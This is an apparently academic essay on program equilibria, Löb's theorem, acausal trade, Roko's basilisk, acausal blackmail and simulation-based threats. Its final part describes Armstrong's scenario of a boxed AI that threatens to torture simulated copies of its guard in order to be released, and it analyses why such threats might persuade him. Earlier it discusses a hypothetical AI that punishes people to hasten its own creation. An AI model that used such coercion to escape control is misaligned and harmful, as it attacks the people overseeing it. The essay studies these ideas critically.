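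Game theorists have studied this regress in a simpler setting, where each player submits a program that reads the other player's program before it chooses. In 2004 Moshe Tennenholtz defined a program equilibrium as a pair of programs where neither player could do better by submitting a different one. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) explains the idea with a prisoner's dilemma. Each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0.

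The simplest way to avoid the regress is to compare the programs' source code. A program now usually called CliqueBot cooperates if the other program is identical to it, character for character, and defects otherwise. If your opponent submits CliqueBot, you get 2 by submitting it too and at most 1 by submitting anything else, so two CliqueBots are in equilibrium. But if you add a harmless comment to your copy, both programs defect. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) compares a world of such programs to an all-out war between incompatible cliques.

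Another way is for a program to cooperate outright with a small probability, and otherwise simulate its opponent and copy what the simulation does. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) discusses this program, which Oesterheld had proposed earlier. Suppose the probability is 5%. When two of these programs meet, the chain of simulations ends after an average of 20 runs. The last program in the chain cooperates, the one that simulated it copies this, and so on back to the start. A player who submits a program that always defects against this program gets 3 in 5% of cases and 1 in the rest, an average of 1.10. She would have got 2 by submitting the copying program.

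This method fails with three players. Each program has two others to simulate, so each run starts 1.9 more runs on average, and the number of simulations grows exponentially. Cooper and colleagues solve this by letting all the programs read the same sequence of random numbers, which determines in advance how deep the simulations go. They also show that without this shared randomness, programs based on simulation can't reach every outcome that program equilibrium allows. Agents that have never been in contact have no shared source of random numbers.

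### Why two FairBots cooperate

Barasz and colleagues replace simulation with proof. Their FairBot searches for a proof that its opponent will cooperate with it, cooperates if it finds one, and defects otherwise. If its proof system proves only truths, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it, so no opponent can exploit it.

FairBot cooperates with another FairBot, though this is harder to see. Each program's search seems to depend on the other's succeeding first, so one would expect both searches to fail and both programs to defect. Critch asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what would happen, and all of them got it wrong at first or gave a bad argument for the right answer.

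The reason is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. It applies to proof systems that can prove statements about arithmetic, and therefore about their own proofs, which can be encoded as numbers. Löb's theorem states that if such a system proves "if P is provable, then P is true", it also proves P. The system can therefore prove "if P is provable, then P is true" only for statements that it can prove anyway. This is strange, because one would expect a decent system to prove it for any statement, including an unproved conjecture such as the Riemann hypothesis.

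The proof uses a sentence that refers to itself. Suppose that the system has proved "if P is provable, then P". Using a technique of Gödel's, construct a sentence L that amounts to "if L is provable, then P". The system can now reason as follows:

1. Suppose L is provable. Then it is also provable that L is provable, since the system can check the proof.
2. From L, together with the fact that L is provable, P follows. So P is provable.
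3. If P is provable, then P is true, by the starting assumption.
4. So if L is provable, then P. But that is just what L states, so the system has now proved L.
5. Since L is provable, P follows.

Let P be "both FairBots cooperate". If P is provable, each FairBot will find a proof that the other cooperates, so both will cooperate and P will be true. The system can therefore prove "if P is provable, then P" by inspecting the two programs, and by Löb's theorem it can prove P. Each FairBot finds that proof and cooperates.

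It matters that FairBot needs a proof to cooperate rather than to defect. Two programs that cooperate unless they can prove that their opponent will defect end up defecting against each other, even though their rule sounds friendlier than FairBot's, because the argument above still works with "cooperate" and "defect" swapped. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) use the same symmetry to solve the open problem of what happens when FairBot meets one of these programs. They show that a program and its mirror image must make opposite choices against each other. Since FairBot can't be exploited, it must defect while the other program cooperates.

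FairBot also cooperates with programs that always cooperate, although it could safely defect against them. Barasz and colleagues think this is a waste. Their PrudentBot cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it and would defect against a program that always defects. It therefore cooperates with FairBot and with other PrudentBots, but defects against programs that always cooperate. Because these programs reason about each other's behaviour, they can cooperate even if they are written in different programming languages and, within limits, use different proof systems.

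Another program, the closest to what A does in step 3, cooperates if it can prove that its own cooperation would imply its opponent's. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* lists it among programs that reach cooperative equilibria.

### Proofs of limited length

FairBot as described may have to search through infinitely many proofs, which no real computer can do. Critch studies a version that checks only proofs of up to *k* characters and defects if none of them shows that the other agent will cooperate. The proof of mutual cooperation has to discuss programs that search up to *k*, so it gets longer as *k* grows, but only roughly as fast as the number of digits in *k*. A million has 20 binary digits, and 10^100 has 333. Once *k* is large enough, the proof fits within the limit. Critch proves a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length and concludes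 that two such FairBots cooperate for every *k* above some threshold. They can have different limits and different code, provided that each will cooperate once it finds the proof.

Nobody knows how high the threshold is. *Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026) lists this as an open problem and suggests starting with two specific programs in a weak proof system and finding the limit at which they begin to cooperate. Cooper and colleagues doubt that proofs will be practical when the opponent is something like a large neural network, because it may be impossible to prove anything useful about what it will do.

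The person who submits the program doesn't need an unusual decision theory for any of this. Her opponent's program reads hers, so her choice of program causes its response, and a causal reasoner can therefore submit FairBot. The two camps disagree only about the moment when FairBot prints its answer. By then, printing "defect" would have no effect on the other program, so it seems to gain 1. Critch replies that the gain doesn't exist, because a program that would print "defect" at that point is a different program, and its opponent would have read that one instead.

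### Without the source code

Agents that cannot interact cannot read each other's code. Barasz and colleagues call their own assumption, a perfectly reliable exchange of source code, notably artificial. They ask whether their results imply that sufficiently intelligent and rational agents will cooperate in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, and answer "no, not yet".

In a model by Duclaux and colleagues, each program receives only a set of probabilities about which program it is facing. They prove that if each player can always change what her program does without changing what the other side observes, and nobody randomizes, the only stable outcomes are those of the original game. In a prisoner's dilemma, this means that both defect. A and B are in this position because B observes nothing about A's code. A could swap a program that plants for one that doesn't, and B's information would stay the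 same.

Defenders of acausal trade can object that the theorem holds B's information fixed while varying A's program, as a causal reasoner would. On their view, B's model of A would have been different if A's program had been different, even though nothing passes between them. Whether that is true depends on where B's model comes from. If B knows only what sorts of AI tend to arise, it is forecasting like the predictor who filled the boxes according to nationality, and neither causal nor functional decision theory seems to give A a reason to plant. An evidential reasoner might still plant, if her planting were strong enough evidence of what agents of her kind tend to do.

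B could do better if it could work out A's program in detail and run it, but it has no way to tell which of the possible programs to run. There are about 2 × 10^90 programs only 300 bits long, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, and a mind would need a much longer program. Sceptics conclude that even a superintelligence could not model its possible partners accurately enough to know what each would do. The usual example of acausal trade involves two agents who each have an accurate model of the other, but it leaves out how they got those models.

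Traders might be able to learn about one another from simulated histories. *If we're in a sim, it's being used for acausal trade* argues that anyone who simulated a civilization like ours, even for entertainment, would find out who ends up with power, what they value and whether they want to trade. This might work for a few civilizations, but not for all of them. Suppose B simulates a thousand civilizations out of a trillion and carves in proportion to how many of those thousand plant. Each civilization is very unlikely to be in the sample, so each has reason to leave the planting to others. They can avoid this if each treats its own choice as evidence about what the rest will choose, but then they are relying on ECL again.

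### What a possible partner is worth

Suppose planting the orchard costs A 1 unit of value, and B's statues would be worth 1,000 to A. Each probability in this table assumes that everything above it has gone well:

| | Probability | What remains of the 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| An agent like B exists | 10% | 100 |
| A is right about what B wants | 20% | 20 |
| B's forecast depends on what A does | 5% | 1 |
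| B carries out its side | 50% | 0.5 |

None of these figures is extremely low, yet A should expect to get back only half of what it gives up. The third row is the difference between two probabilities, which also decided the case of the twins. If B would forecast planting 55% of the time when A plants and 50% of the time when A doesn't, the figure is 5%.

Stuart Armstrong has modelled the search for partners as many separate rooms, each of which may or may not contain an agent. An agent can act only in its own room, where it can give up some of what it wants to provide what others want. Armstrong found that most of the difficulties were practical, though he had expected subtle, theoretical ones. Some agents may be too unusual for anyone to guess that they exist. Agents may also have incompatible goals or conflicting ideas of fairness, and their makers may have designed them not to trade.

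However, Armstrong suggests that there may be so many agents that a lot of trade happens anyway. If the same orchard would satisfy three agents like B, and each had the same chance of reciprocating, A would expect 1.5 units in return for the 1 it gives up. But there may also be agents that would carve statues for anyone who leaves the soil bare. If they are as likely and as generous as the agents that want orchards, A loses as much by planting as it gains, and it also loses the resources it used on the trees. A therefore needs some reason to think that more agents want orchards than want bare soil. Pascal's argument for betting on God has the same problem, because there could be rival gods.

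### Arguments instead of models

Proponents reply that traders don't need detailed models of each other. The forum post *acausal normalcy* argues that writing out arguments about each other takes agents much less computation than running simulations, because nested arguments can end where nested simulations do not.

Besides Löb's theorem, the post mentions a simpler result called Payor's lemma. Suppose each member of a group cooperates if she can prove this conditional: if it is provable that everyone cooperates, then everyone does. To prove the conditional, assume it is provable that everyone cooperates. Then the conditional is provable too, because its second half is, so every member finds a proof of it and cooperates. This reasoning proves the conditional, so all the members find it and cooperate. The argument needs no sentence that refers to itself, and it works for a group of any size.

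This improves on simulation because B would no longer have to predict everything about A, only whether A follows a simple rule that many minds might think of. If that raised the third figure in the table from 5% to 25%, A could expect 2.5 units in return for its 1. But the proof still starts from the premise that every member follows the rule, just as the FairBot proof starts from an inspection of both programs. Members can know this if they can read each other's code, but distant agents have to guess. A short argument saves computing time, but it isn't evidence that any distant agent has accepted it or wants orchards.

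A commenter on *acausal normalcy* wondered whether this proposal is just ECL, which doesn't require simulations either. The two do seem to converge. As A relies more on a rule that any similar reasoner would accept, it relies less on a model of B in particular, and its case depends more on the unmeasured correlation between agents.

### Checking up, and unequal partners

In an ordinary trade, each party finds out beforehand what the other wants and checks afterwards that it got what it was promised. Acausal traders have to trade without either step. People sometimes do without one of them, as when someone leaves money in her will for a purpose she won't live to see.

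One objection is that A should let B carve and then not plant. The standard answer is that B would have predicted this, so an agent disposed to cheat at the last moment never gets an offer. This answer works if B predicts as well as FairBot, which can read the other agent's whole program. It is weaker if B's forecast depends only slightly on what A actually does. In the table, cheating lowers the chance that B helps by only 5 percentage points and spares A all the work of planting.

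The partners must also be close enough in power for the weaker one to have something worth offering. An agent with a galaxy may be able to make for itself, with fewer resources, anything that an agent with a single planet could provide. The partners may also differ in how well they can predict each other. A human who tries to trade with a superintelligence can't model it well enough to make her help depend on its choice, so to the superintelligence she looks like someone who will help no matter what it does, and PrudentBot defects against programs that cooperate unconditionally.

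### Agents that don't exist

If A is willing to trade with agents that might exist, it is not obvious why it should stop there. Suppose a coin toss decides whether engineers build A or B, and the one they build gets 100 units of resources. With the same diminishing returns as in the earlier table on ECL, each agent's value is the square root of what anyone spends on its goal. Before the toss, these are the expected values for each agent:

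- whichever exists keeps everything: 0.5 × √100 = 5
- whichever exists spends half on the other's goal: √50 ≈ 7.1

Both would therefore have agreed to share. But once the engineers have built A, sharing would require A to put half its resources into orchards for an agent that was never built, and get nothing in return. Updateless reasoners might share anyway, for the same reason that they pay in counterfactual mugging.

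Armstrong notes that if everyone made such a deal with every possible agent, including those that could never exist, they would all end up maximizing a single joint utility function. He thinks this is a possible option but sees several problems. It is unclear why an agent would accept a deal that gives it nothing at the moment it accepts, how agents would come to share the same starting probabilities, or how hard they should try to avoid dealing with logically impossible agents, such as the rulers of a world where two and two make five. His own model rules out this whole kind of deal, so an agent owes nothing to those whose values it might have had.

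### Dividing the gains

Even two agents that could read each other's code would have to agree on terms. Tennenholtz proved that program equilibria can produce any feasible result that gives each player at least the payoff the others can't prevent her from getting. In Critch's game, either player can be sure of 1 by defecting. An equilibrium can therefore give each player 2, but it can also have you always cooperate while your opponent defects 40% of the time, which gives you 1.2 on average and her 2.4. If each program defects as soon as the other departs from this arrangement, neither player can gain by submitting a different program, and you still get more than if you both defected.

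The theorem gives no reason to prefer either arrangement. If you submit a program that accepts only equal shares and your opponent submits one that accepts only 2.4, both will defect and you will get 1 each. Barasz and colleagues acknowledge that programs like FairBot turn other games into bargaining problems without solving those problems. They find it even harder to imagine how three agents would divide a prize they get only if a majority agrees on the split. Armstrong's model avoids the issue by assuming that both sides of a fair deal gain the same amount. Treutlein suggests that everyone might settle on the Nash bargaining solution, but this would help only if the agents also agreed about what each would get without a deal.

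A player does better if others expect her to insist on 2.4 than if they expect her to settle for 2. So each player has a reason to be predictably stubborn, and perhaps to be predictably willing to harm anyone who refuses her terms.

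## Threats from agents that do not yet exist

If people can predict that a player will harm anyone who refuses her terms, they may give in, so that she never has to harm anybody. An acausal threat is supposed to work in the same way, even though nobody sends it, because the target predicts the threat and gives in. In the best-known example, Roko's basilisk, the threat comes from an AI that nobody has built yet.

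### Roko's argument

In July 2010 a *Less Wrong* user called Roko wrote a post about how much people should give to prevent human extinction. Yudkowsky, who founded the forum, had proposed that a superintelligence should pursue humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition", which is roughly what people would want if they knew more and thought more clearly. Roko suggested that such an AI might do something terrible for the greater good:

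1. A benevolent superintelligence may exist one day.
2. It will wish it had existed sooner, because people die every day whom it could have saved.
3. Some people alive now can foresee that it might punish anyone who knew what was at stake and did not give all they could.
4. People who foresee this will give more, which makes the AI likely to arrive sooner.
5. The AI therefore has reason to be the sort of agent that punishes them.

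Roko added that the AI would be especially likely to target people who had thought about this argument, since they could better predict what it would do. If so, reading the post put you in danger, which is why the idea is called a basilisk. A basilisk is a legendary reptile that kills with a glance, and a 1988 story by David Langford used the word for images that destroy the mind of anyone who sees them.

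Roko meant the argument as a reason not to build an AI that pursues coherent extrapolated volition, though many later accounts present it as an appeal for donations. *Roko's basilisk*, an article on a wiki critical of the forum, describes a cheap way he proposed for existing donors to escape the threat. They would buy a lottery ticket and firmly intend to give away the winnings. If the Everett interpretation is right, they would win in some branch of the world and pay their share there.

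### The deletion and the ban

Yudkowsky replied angrily, partly in capitals, and called Roko an idiot. Within about four hours, Yudkowsky had deleted the post and its comments, leaving a notice that the post had caused "actual psychological damage to at least some readers". He then banned the topic from the forum for about five years.

The ban made the idea famous and stopped forum users from explaining what they thought of it, so outsiders tended to assume that they believed it. According to LessWrong's page on the affair, most commenters had rejected the argument at the time, and articles that claimed otherwise cited no evidence except the ban.

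Reports of panic are hard to check. Roko wrote that an unnamed person at the Singularity Institute, a research organization connected to the forum, had suffered terrible nightmares. In 2014 Slate reported that the post had given several users nightmares and brought them to the point of breakdown, a claim that *I probably should have worked in a Matrix reference* later repeated. Gwern, a long-standing user, thought that only a few people on the forum took the idea very seriously. Some people were certainly upset, though nobody seems to have counted them. Roko himself wrote a few months later that he wished he had never come across these ideas.

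In 2014 Yudkowsky said he had never thought Roko's scenario was right, and that he had deleted the post because some variant of it might work and no reader could benefit from seeing it. He also said he had been shocked that someone who believed they had found a dangerous idea would publish it. His 2010 comment largely fits this account. In it, he doubted that anyone knew enough about superintelligences to be at risk, but he also warned that the post might give superintelligences more reason to blackmail people. He has since called the deletion a huge mistake.

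### What the AI would gain by punishing

The fifth premise is doubtful if the AI is supposed to be benevolent. Yudkowsky thinks that an AI with humane values would not torture people for failing to donate, and that anyone who expected a design to do so would build a different one. *Roko's basilisk may work on humans*, a post that argues the usual refutations are inconclusive, therefore drops the assumption that the AI is benevolent. Its basilisk has some goal of its own and wants to exist in as many possible worlds as it can.

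Whatever its values, the AI may also have no reason to carry out the threat. By the time it can punish anyone, people have already helped or not helped. Punishing those who did not help would use resources without making the AI exist any sooner, so an AI that follows causal decision theory (CDT) would not do it. An evidential reasoner would not do it either, because it already knows when it was built and its choice gives it no further evidence about that. Only an AI that chooses updatelessly, or treats its choice as fixing what people predicted, might punish them.

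The target doesn't need an unusual decision theory to take the threat into account. If she expects the AI to punish people who did not help, she can reason causally that helping now would lead it to spare her later. The AI does have to reason unusually, because it acts last, when punishing her can no longer affect whether she helped.

Yudkowsky accepts that this first objection is not decisive. He rejects CDT, and an AI that would keep its side of an acausal bargain might also carry out an acausal threat. His main objection concerns what people know. *LessWrong*'s page illustrates it with Alice and Bob, who is not yet born. Bob's program will do things Alice likes if she leaves him a large sum of money, and things she dislikes if she doesn't. Alice has an exact copy of the program, so she knows what it will do. If the program had been harmless, she would have known that too and kept her money.

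Nobody is in Alice's position with an unbuilt superintelligence. To see why this matters, let *a* be the probability that someone who has heard Roko's argument helps if the AI really will punish people who don't. Let *b* be the probability that she helps if the AI really won't. Her help is worth *h* to the AI, and punishing her would cost it *k*. A policy of punishing pays only if:

(*a* − *b*) × *h* > (1 − *a*) × *k*

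The left side is the extra help the AI can expect from each person. The right side is the expected loss from punishing her, which the AI incurs only if she does not help.

It is easy to mistake *b* for the probability that she would help if she had never heard of the argument. Frightening people might well get some of them to help, but they would be just as frightened if the AI turned out to be harmless, because their fear comes from something they read online and not from the AI's code. So the two probabilities are nearly the same. In this table, help is worth 1,000 units and punishing one person costs 1:

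| Chance she helps if the AI will punish (*a*) | Chance she helps if it won't (*b*) | Extra help | Cost of punishing | Net result for the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1% | 10 | 0.98 | +9.02 |
| 1.05% | 1% | 0.5 | 0.99 | −0.49 |
| 1% | 1% | 0 | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| 0.9% | 1% | −1 | 0.99 | −1.99 |

The case in the last row is possible because threats can backfire. One commenter told Roko that people who feared torture would be more likely to storm the institute with pitchforks than to send it money, and Roko replied that he was on the mob's side.

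The AI would do best if people believed it would punish them and it then avoided the effort of punishing them. A target who gives in therefore has to be able to tell a real threat from a bluff. Yudkowsky compares this to a prisoner's dilemma in which each player wants to be trusted and then defect. Two AIs that knew each other very well and both wanted to cooperate might overcome this problem. He thinks no human could overcome it, even one trying to be blackmailed.

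### Making punishment cheaper

*Roko's basilisk may work on humans* replies that the AI could punish people in only a small, randomly chosen share of the worlds where it exists. If it punished in one world in a million, the cost in the table would fall from about 1 to about a millionth, and the gap between *a* and *b* would then have to be only about one in a billion.

However, people would have to respond to the difference between an AI that never punishes and one that punishes one time in a million, which is even harder to predict. If that difference doesn't lead people to help the AI more, the AI loses by punishing, however few resources it uses. The AI also might not control how much it loses. The post itself considers the possibility that friendlier superintelligences would take resources from any AI that tortured people. Even if they took only a millionth of everything the AI could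 reach, that might be more than it stood to gain.

The same post argues that the basilisk must have some power over people, since many remain disturbed by it after hearing the refutations. But people can be disturbed by a threat without helping the AI, even if no AI will ever carry the threat out. One commenter suggested a better test: write a program that reasons its way into giving in to an acausal threat, then check whether each step is valid.

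### Never giving in

The gap between *a* and *b* is also zero if the target would not help under threat, however well she could predict the AI. In a 2010 comment, Yudkowsky called it an obvious equilibrium to accept every beneficial acausal trade and ignore every attempt at acausal blackmail. A commenter on *(Why) Does the Basilisk Argument fail?* uses functional decision theory (FDT) to make a similar point, that agents who reliably ignore blackmail do better than agents who sometimes give in because they are seldom blackmailed.

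Refusing the threat is useful to people who can't follow the rest of the argument, because it works whether or not they could predict the AI. But nobody has proved this as a theorem. *LessWrong*'s page recommends refusal as the best general response but acknowledges that nobody has yet formally defined an equilibrium free of blackmail.

Schwarz doubts that refusing blackmail is always rational, even against an excellent predictor. Suppose you have done something that would ruin you if it became public, and a blackmailer will keep quiet if you pay him $1. He is extremely good at predicting who will pay, though not infallible, and you are certain you will never be in such a situation again. According to Schwarz, FDT tells you not to pay, because people who don't pay are less likely to face blackmail. He thinks you would be insane to take this advice, because you are already facing blackmail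 and can't choose not to be.

The advice also depends on how good the predictor is. Suppose ruin would cost you $1,000,000, and the blackmailer threatens everyone he expects to pay and always carries out his threat if they refuse. If he is wrong about 1% of people, these are the average losses:

| | Someone who always pays | Someone who always refuses |
|---|---|---|
| He demands $1 | $0.99 | $10,000 |
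| He demands $100,000 | $99,000 | $10,000 |

Agents who refuse to pay do better when the demand is large. When it is $1, they do better only if the blackmailer is wrong less than about once in a million times. So even an agent who chooses the policy that looked best beforehand should sometimes pay when the demand is small and the blackmailer makes mistakes.

Schwarz also points out that you can discourage blackmailers without FDT. In another of his examples, Stormy could blackmail Donald over an indiscretion. Donald could refuse to pay and expose her as a blackmailer, but the indiscretion would then come out and both would suffer. If he cares only about his reputation, he will pay, and Stormy can foresee this. If he is so proud that he would rather they both suffer than pay her, he will refuse, even if he is a causal reasoner. Stormy can foresee that too, so she leaves him alone.

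Schwarz's argument for paying a blackmailer doesn't apply to Roko's basilisk. His blackmailer has made a demand and will clearly ruin you if you refuse, whereas Roko's AI has made no demand and might never exist. A causal reasoner only has to consider how likely a future AI is to punish her for not helping, and she has little reason to expect punishment, since the AI would probably gain nothing from it.

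### Opposing demands

Even someone willing to give in would have to know what the AI wanted. For every AI that would punish people for not helping to build it, there might be another that would punish them for helping its rival, or for taking threats from the future seriously. Pascal's wager has the same difficulty with rival gods. If the possible demands are evenly balanced, the fear of punishment is no reason to do one thing rather than another.

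*Roko's basilisk may work on humans* disputes the comparison with Pascal's wager. We know almost nothing about which gods might exist, but a superintelligence could well arise on this planet within decades, and it would probably be glad that people had built it. AIs that want people to build them may therefore outnumber AIs that want people not to. The post also suggests that rival AIs could agree on a joint demand, since acausal cooperation is supposed to solve this sort of problem.

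The first point is reasonable, so the demands may not cancel out perfectly. But two AIs that both want to exist may still want opposite things from you. If two companies are each trying to build one, working for one company could delay the other's AI or prevent it from ever existing. Rival AIs might settle this between themselves, but their agreement would influence you only if you could work out what it was. It is also unclear why AIs that cooperate so well would agree to spend resources on torture when they could agree not to.

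### Telling a threat from an offer

A rule to accept offers and ignore threats is useful only if you can tell them apart. Suppose your neighbour plans to put up a building that will spoil your view, which is worth $10,000 to you. She says she will cancel it if you pay her $5,000. If she expects to earn $3,000 from the building and would put it up anyway, this is a good offer. You save $5,000 and she gains $2,000. But if the building would lose her money, and she drew up the plans only to make you pay, it is a threat. In both cases, you must choose between paying $5,000 and losing $10,000.

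Someone is threatening you if what she does when you refuse is worse for you than what she would have done with no hope of influencing you. This is a natural test, but you can apply it only if you know her motives, so it would be very hard to apply to an AI that does not exist.

Rewards raise the same problem. A commenter on *(Why) Does the Basilisk Argument fail?* had met two people who hoped that a future AI would reward them for making its creation more likely. Whether this is only an offer, or also a threat to people who don't help, depends on what we compare the AI's policy with. Suppose an AI would otherwise have given everyone 10 units of resources, but instead gives 12 to each person who helped and 8 to each who didn't. Those who didn't help get 2 units less than they would under equal shares, but 8 more than if nobody had built the AI. Agents in ECL faced the same problem when they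 had to decide what each would get without a compromise.

Torture is easier to classify, because an AI with no interest in influencing people would have no reason to torture them. It would choose torture only because people hate it. Yudkowsky calls an agent that makes such threats a "utility function inverter", because it tries to bring about the opposite of what its target values. He thinks rational agents should oppose inverters wherever they find them, to avoid living in a world where such threats are a normal way to negotiate.

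### Commitment races

If targets can discourage threats by committing never to give in, blackmailers can respond by committing to carry out their threats regardless. A blackmailer has no reason to threaten if she sees that her target has already committed, but if the target sees that the blackmailer has already committed, giving in looks like the better choice. Each therefore wants to commit first. If both commit before learning of the other's commitment, the blackmailer carries out the threat and both are worse off.

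The researcher Daniel Kokotajlo calls this a commitment race. It could be especially dangerous for agents that choose updatelessly, because even without acting earlier, they could get ahead by committing before they have thought about what the other side will do. An agent might then commit after barely thinking about the matter, and find out later that it has made a terrible mistake.

Yudkowsky replied that these races happen only if somebody is foolish enough to give way to whoever seems committed. Suppose two players have $10 to divide and get nothing unless they agree. You think $5 each is fair, but the other player demands $6 and says she has committed to accepting nothing less. Yudkowsky would have you agree with a probability slightly below five in six. At exactly five in six, she would get $5 on average, the same as if she had asked for a fair share. If you agree 80% of the time, she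 gets $4.80 on average. Committing earlier doesn't help her, because your answer depends on what she demands, not on when she committed.

This removes the incentive to race, but if she demands $6 anyway, you get only $3.20 on average, and one time in five you both get nothing. It also relies on a shared idea of what is fair. If she sincerely thinks she deserves $6, perhaps because she did more of the work, you will both lose money because you disagree, even though she is not trying to exploit you. Yudkowsky says he expects the correct version of this reasoning to cover every case, but he has not proved it.

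Commitment races are a more realistic worry for superintelligences than for people. People are hard to threaten acausally because they can't predict an unbuilt AI in enough detail, but two superintelligences with each other's code would not have this protection.

### Tiny probabilities of vast penalties

None of this shows that the probability of punishment is zero. An AI might punish people by mistake, out of spite, or for a reason no human has thought of. If the penalty is terrible enough, multiplying it by even a tiny probability could give a large number.

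This is a version of Pascal's mugging, a problem that Yudkowsky described in 2007. Bostrom later told it as a story about a mugger who has forgotten his weapon. The mugger asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to bring back twice the money the next day. Pascal doesn't believe him, so the mugger keeps raising the offer until it reaches 1,000 quadrillion happy days of life. Pascal still thinks the mugger is almost certainly lying, but he can't make the probability low enough to offset the size of the prize, so he hands over the wallet.

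Suppose helping to build the basilisk would lose you 1 unit of utility and being punished by it would lose you 10^15. If helping lowered your chance of punishment by one in a trillion, it would save you 1,000 units in expectation, so helping would be the better choice. Roko thought the danger was much more likely, with a probability of something like 1 in 500.

Whether to help depends on how much helping would change your chance of punishment, not on how high that chance is. If some AIs would punish you for not helping and others would punish you for helping, you may not know whether helping raises or lowers your overall chance of punishment. A more severe punishment makes either mistake worse but doesn't resolve that uncertainty, just as a larger universe makes either mistake worse when someone can't tell whether helping distant agents would do good or harm.

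If you had some reason to think that helping lowered your chance of punishment, you would need a different reply. One is that utility has limits. If the most you could lose is a million units, then avoiding a one-in-a-trillion chance of losing them is worth only a millionth of a unit, and you should not give up 1 unit to do so. Another is that the probability you assign to a threat should fall as the threat grows, since anyone can name a bigger number without giving more evidence for it. People also point out that someone who gives in to such threats will soon lose everything, because anyone can make another.

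These replies have problems. It is hard to say where the limit on utility should be, and the probability of a threat might not fall fast enough. Wilkinson's argument that refusing to be fanatical has worse consequences than fanaticism also applies here. But these problems face anyone who maximizes expected utility without a limit. Such a person would also have to take every street preacher's threats seriously, and would have no particular reason to put Roko's AI first.

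### Advice for people who are frightened

About once a month, *Less Wrong*'s moderators hear from a new user who is frightened of the basilisk or something like it. One moderator, who drafted guidance for these users, noticed that they are seldom reassured when someone explains why the threat doesn't work. They think of a special case the explanation left out. The moderator thinks many of them are caught in a loop where looking for a complete refutation keeps the anxiety going.

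The guidance's brief answer to the argument is that a human who vaguely imagines a future AI is nowhere near being able to make a specific deal with it. It also points out that people should stop thinking about acausal threats if doing so is dangerous, and that otherwise worrying about them is mostly a waste of time.

Most of the advice is practical, such as sleeping, exercising, getting fresh air and finding something else interesting to think about. It also recommends talking to a friend in person rather than arguing online, and seeing a therapist if the worry continues. People who have been anxious for more than a month may have depression or an anxiety disorder that needs treatment. The moderator knows roughly a hundred people who take acausal trade seriously and get on with their lives without worrying about extortion, but admits never having watched someone recover from this fear and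 not knowing what works best.

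## Simulations as a source of leverage

An acausal threat works only if the target can predict an agent she has never met. Someone who can copy minds can instead threaten her openly and gain leverage by making her unsure whether she is the original or a copy.

### Dr. Evil and his duplicate

The standard example comes from the philosopher Adam Elga's *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief* (2004). Dr. Evil is safe in a fortress on the moon and about to destroy the Earth. The Philosophy Defense Force, which never lies, sends him a message saying that it has made a duplicate of him and put it in a replica of his fortress, where it has exactly the same experiences as he does, including reading this message. The Force will treat the duplicate well if it surrenders within ten minutes and torture it otherwise. Dr. Evil doesn't care what happens to any duplicate.

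Elga argues that Dr. Evil should surrender anyway, because he can't tell whether he is the duplicate. Both of them remember growing up as a young evil mastermind, so he can't use that memory to work out which one he is. Philosophers call this self-locating uncertainty, which means not knowing which of several subjectively identical observers you are.

Elga's indifference principle is that you should consider yourself equally likely to be any of the people in your world whose state you can't distinguish from your own. If there are *N* duplicates, the probability that you are the original is 1/(*N* + 1), which is 50% with one duplicate and 0.1% with 999. The principle applies only within a single possible world. It doesn't imply a 50% chance that you are a brain in a vat, because a world where you are one is a different world from the one you believe you live in.

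Let *V* be what Dr. Evil loses by surrendering if he is the original, and *T* what he loses by being tortured. His expected losses are:

- surrendering: *V* × 1/(*N* + 1)
- refusing: *T* × *N*/(*N* + 1)

He should surrender if *N* × *T* > *V*. If his plan matters 500 times as much to him as avoiding torture, 501 duplicates are enough.

None of this needs acausal influence. If Dr. Evil is a duplicate, surrendering causes the Force to spare him, and if he is the original, it causes him to lose his plan. A causal reasoner can therefore be captured too, sometimes more easily than an evidential one. Suppose Dr. Evil wants the Earth destroyed whether or not he is a duplicate, and *V* is five times *T*. A causal reasoner thinks that a duplicate's surrender has no effect on the bomb, so his calculation is the same as before and six duplicates are enough to make him surrender. An evidential reasoner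 treats his own surrender as evidence that the original is surrendering too. He therefore expects to lose *V* for certain if he surrenders and at most *T* if he refuses, so he will refuse however many duplicates there are.

Elga is uneasy about his own conclusion because the fate of the Earth might then depend on a "brain race". Dr. Evil could have protected himself by filling his fortress with brains in vats, each in the same state as him and each set to be tortured if it surrendered. With *M* of these brains, he should surrender only if (*N* − *M*) × *T* > *V*. The Force could respond with thousands of duplicates, and he could respond with millions of brains. The blog post *Adam Elga on deterrence* (2007) guesses that Elga himself would not surrender, but admits that nobody can test this.

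Simulation capture is the use of simulated copies for this kind of leverage. It goes back to Stuart Armstrong's version of the case, in which an AI locked in a computer threatens to run millions of copies of its guard and torture those who refuse to let it out. Unlike Dr. Evil, the guard has no guarantee that the threat is true.

Suppose the guard thinks there is a 1% chance that the AI has made 999 copies of him. He can't work out how likely he is to be a copy from Elga's principle alone, because it doesn't compare different possible worlds. He could keep the 1% and divide it among the thousand people in that world, which makes his chance of being a copy just under 1%. Or he could follow the self-indication assumption, which gives more weight to worlds with more people in his situation. The world with copies contains a thousand such people and the other contains one, so his chance of being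 a copy rises to about 91%. Carlsmith (2022), in *A Stranger Priority?*, defends the self-indication assumption against its main rival, though he is unsure how to apply it to the real world. A guard who accepts it is easier to threaten, because the AI can raise his estimate just by claiming to have made more copies, unless he finds larger claims proportionately harder to believe.

### Is indifference justified?

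Elga supports his principle with a story about a man called Al. While Al sleeps, researchers toss a coin with a 10% chance of landing heads, and they duplicate him whichever way it lands. In a second version of the story, the researchers let only Al wake up if the coin lands heads, and only the duplicate if it lands tails. Elga argues that whoever wakes up has learned nothing about the coin and should still give heads a probability of 10%.

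If so, "heads, and I am Al" is one ninth as likely as "tails, and I am the duplicate". It is also one ninth as likely as "tails, and I am Al", because the toss did not affect the duplication. The two tails possibilities are therefore equally likely, and the same follows for the two heads possibilities.

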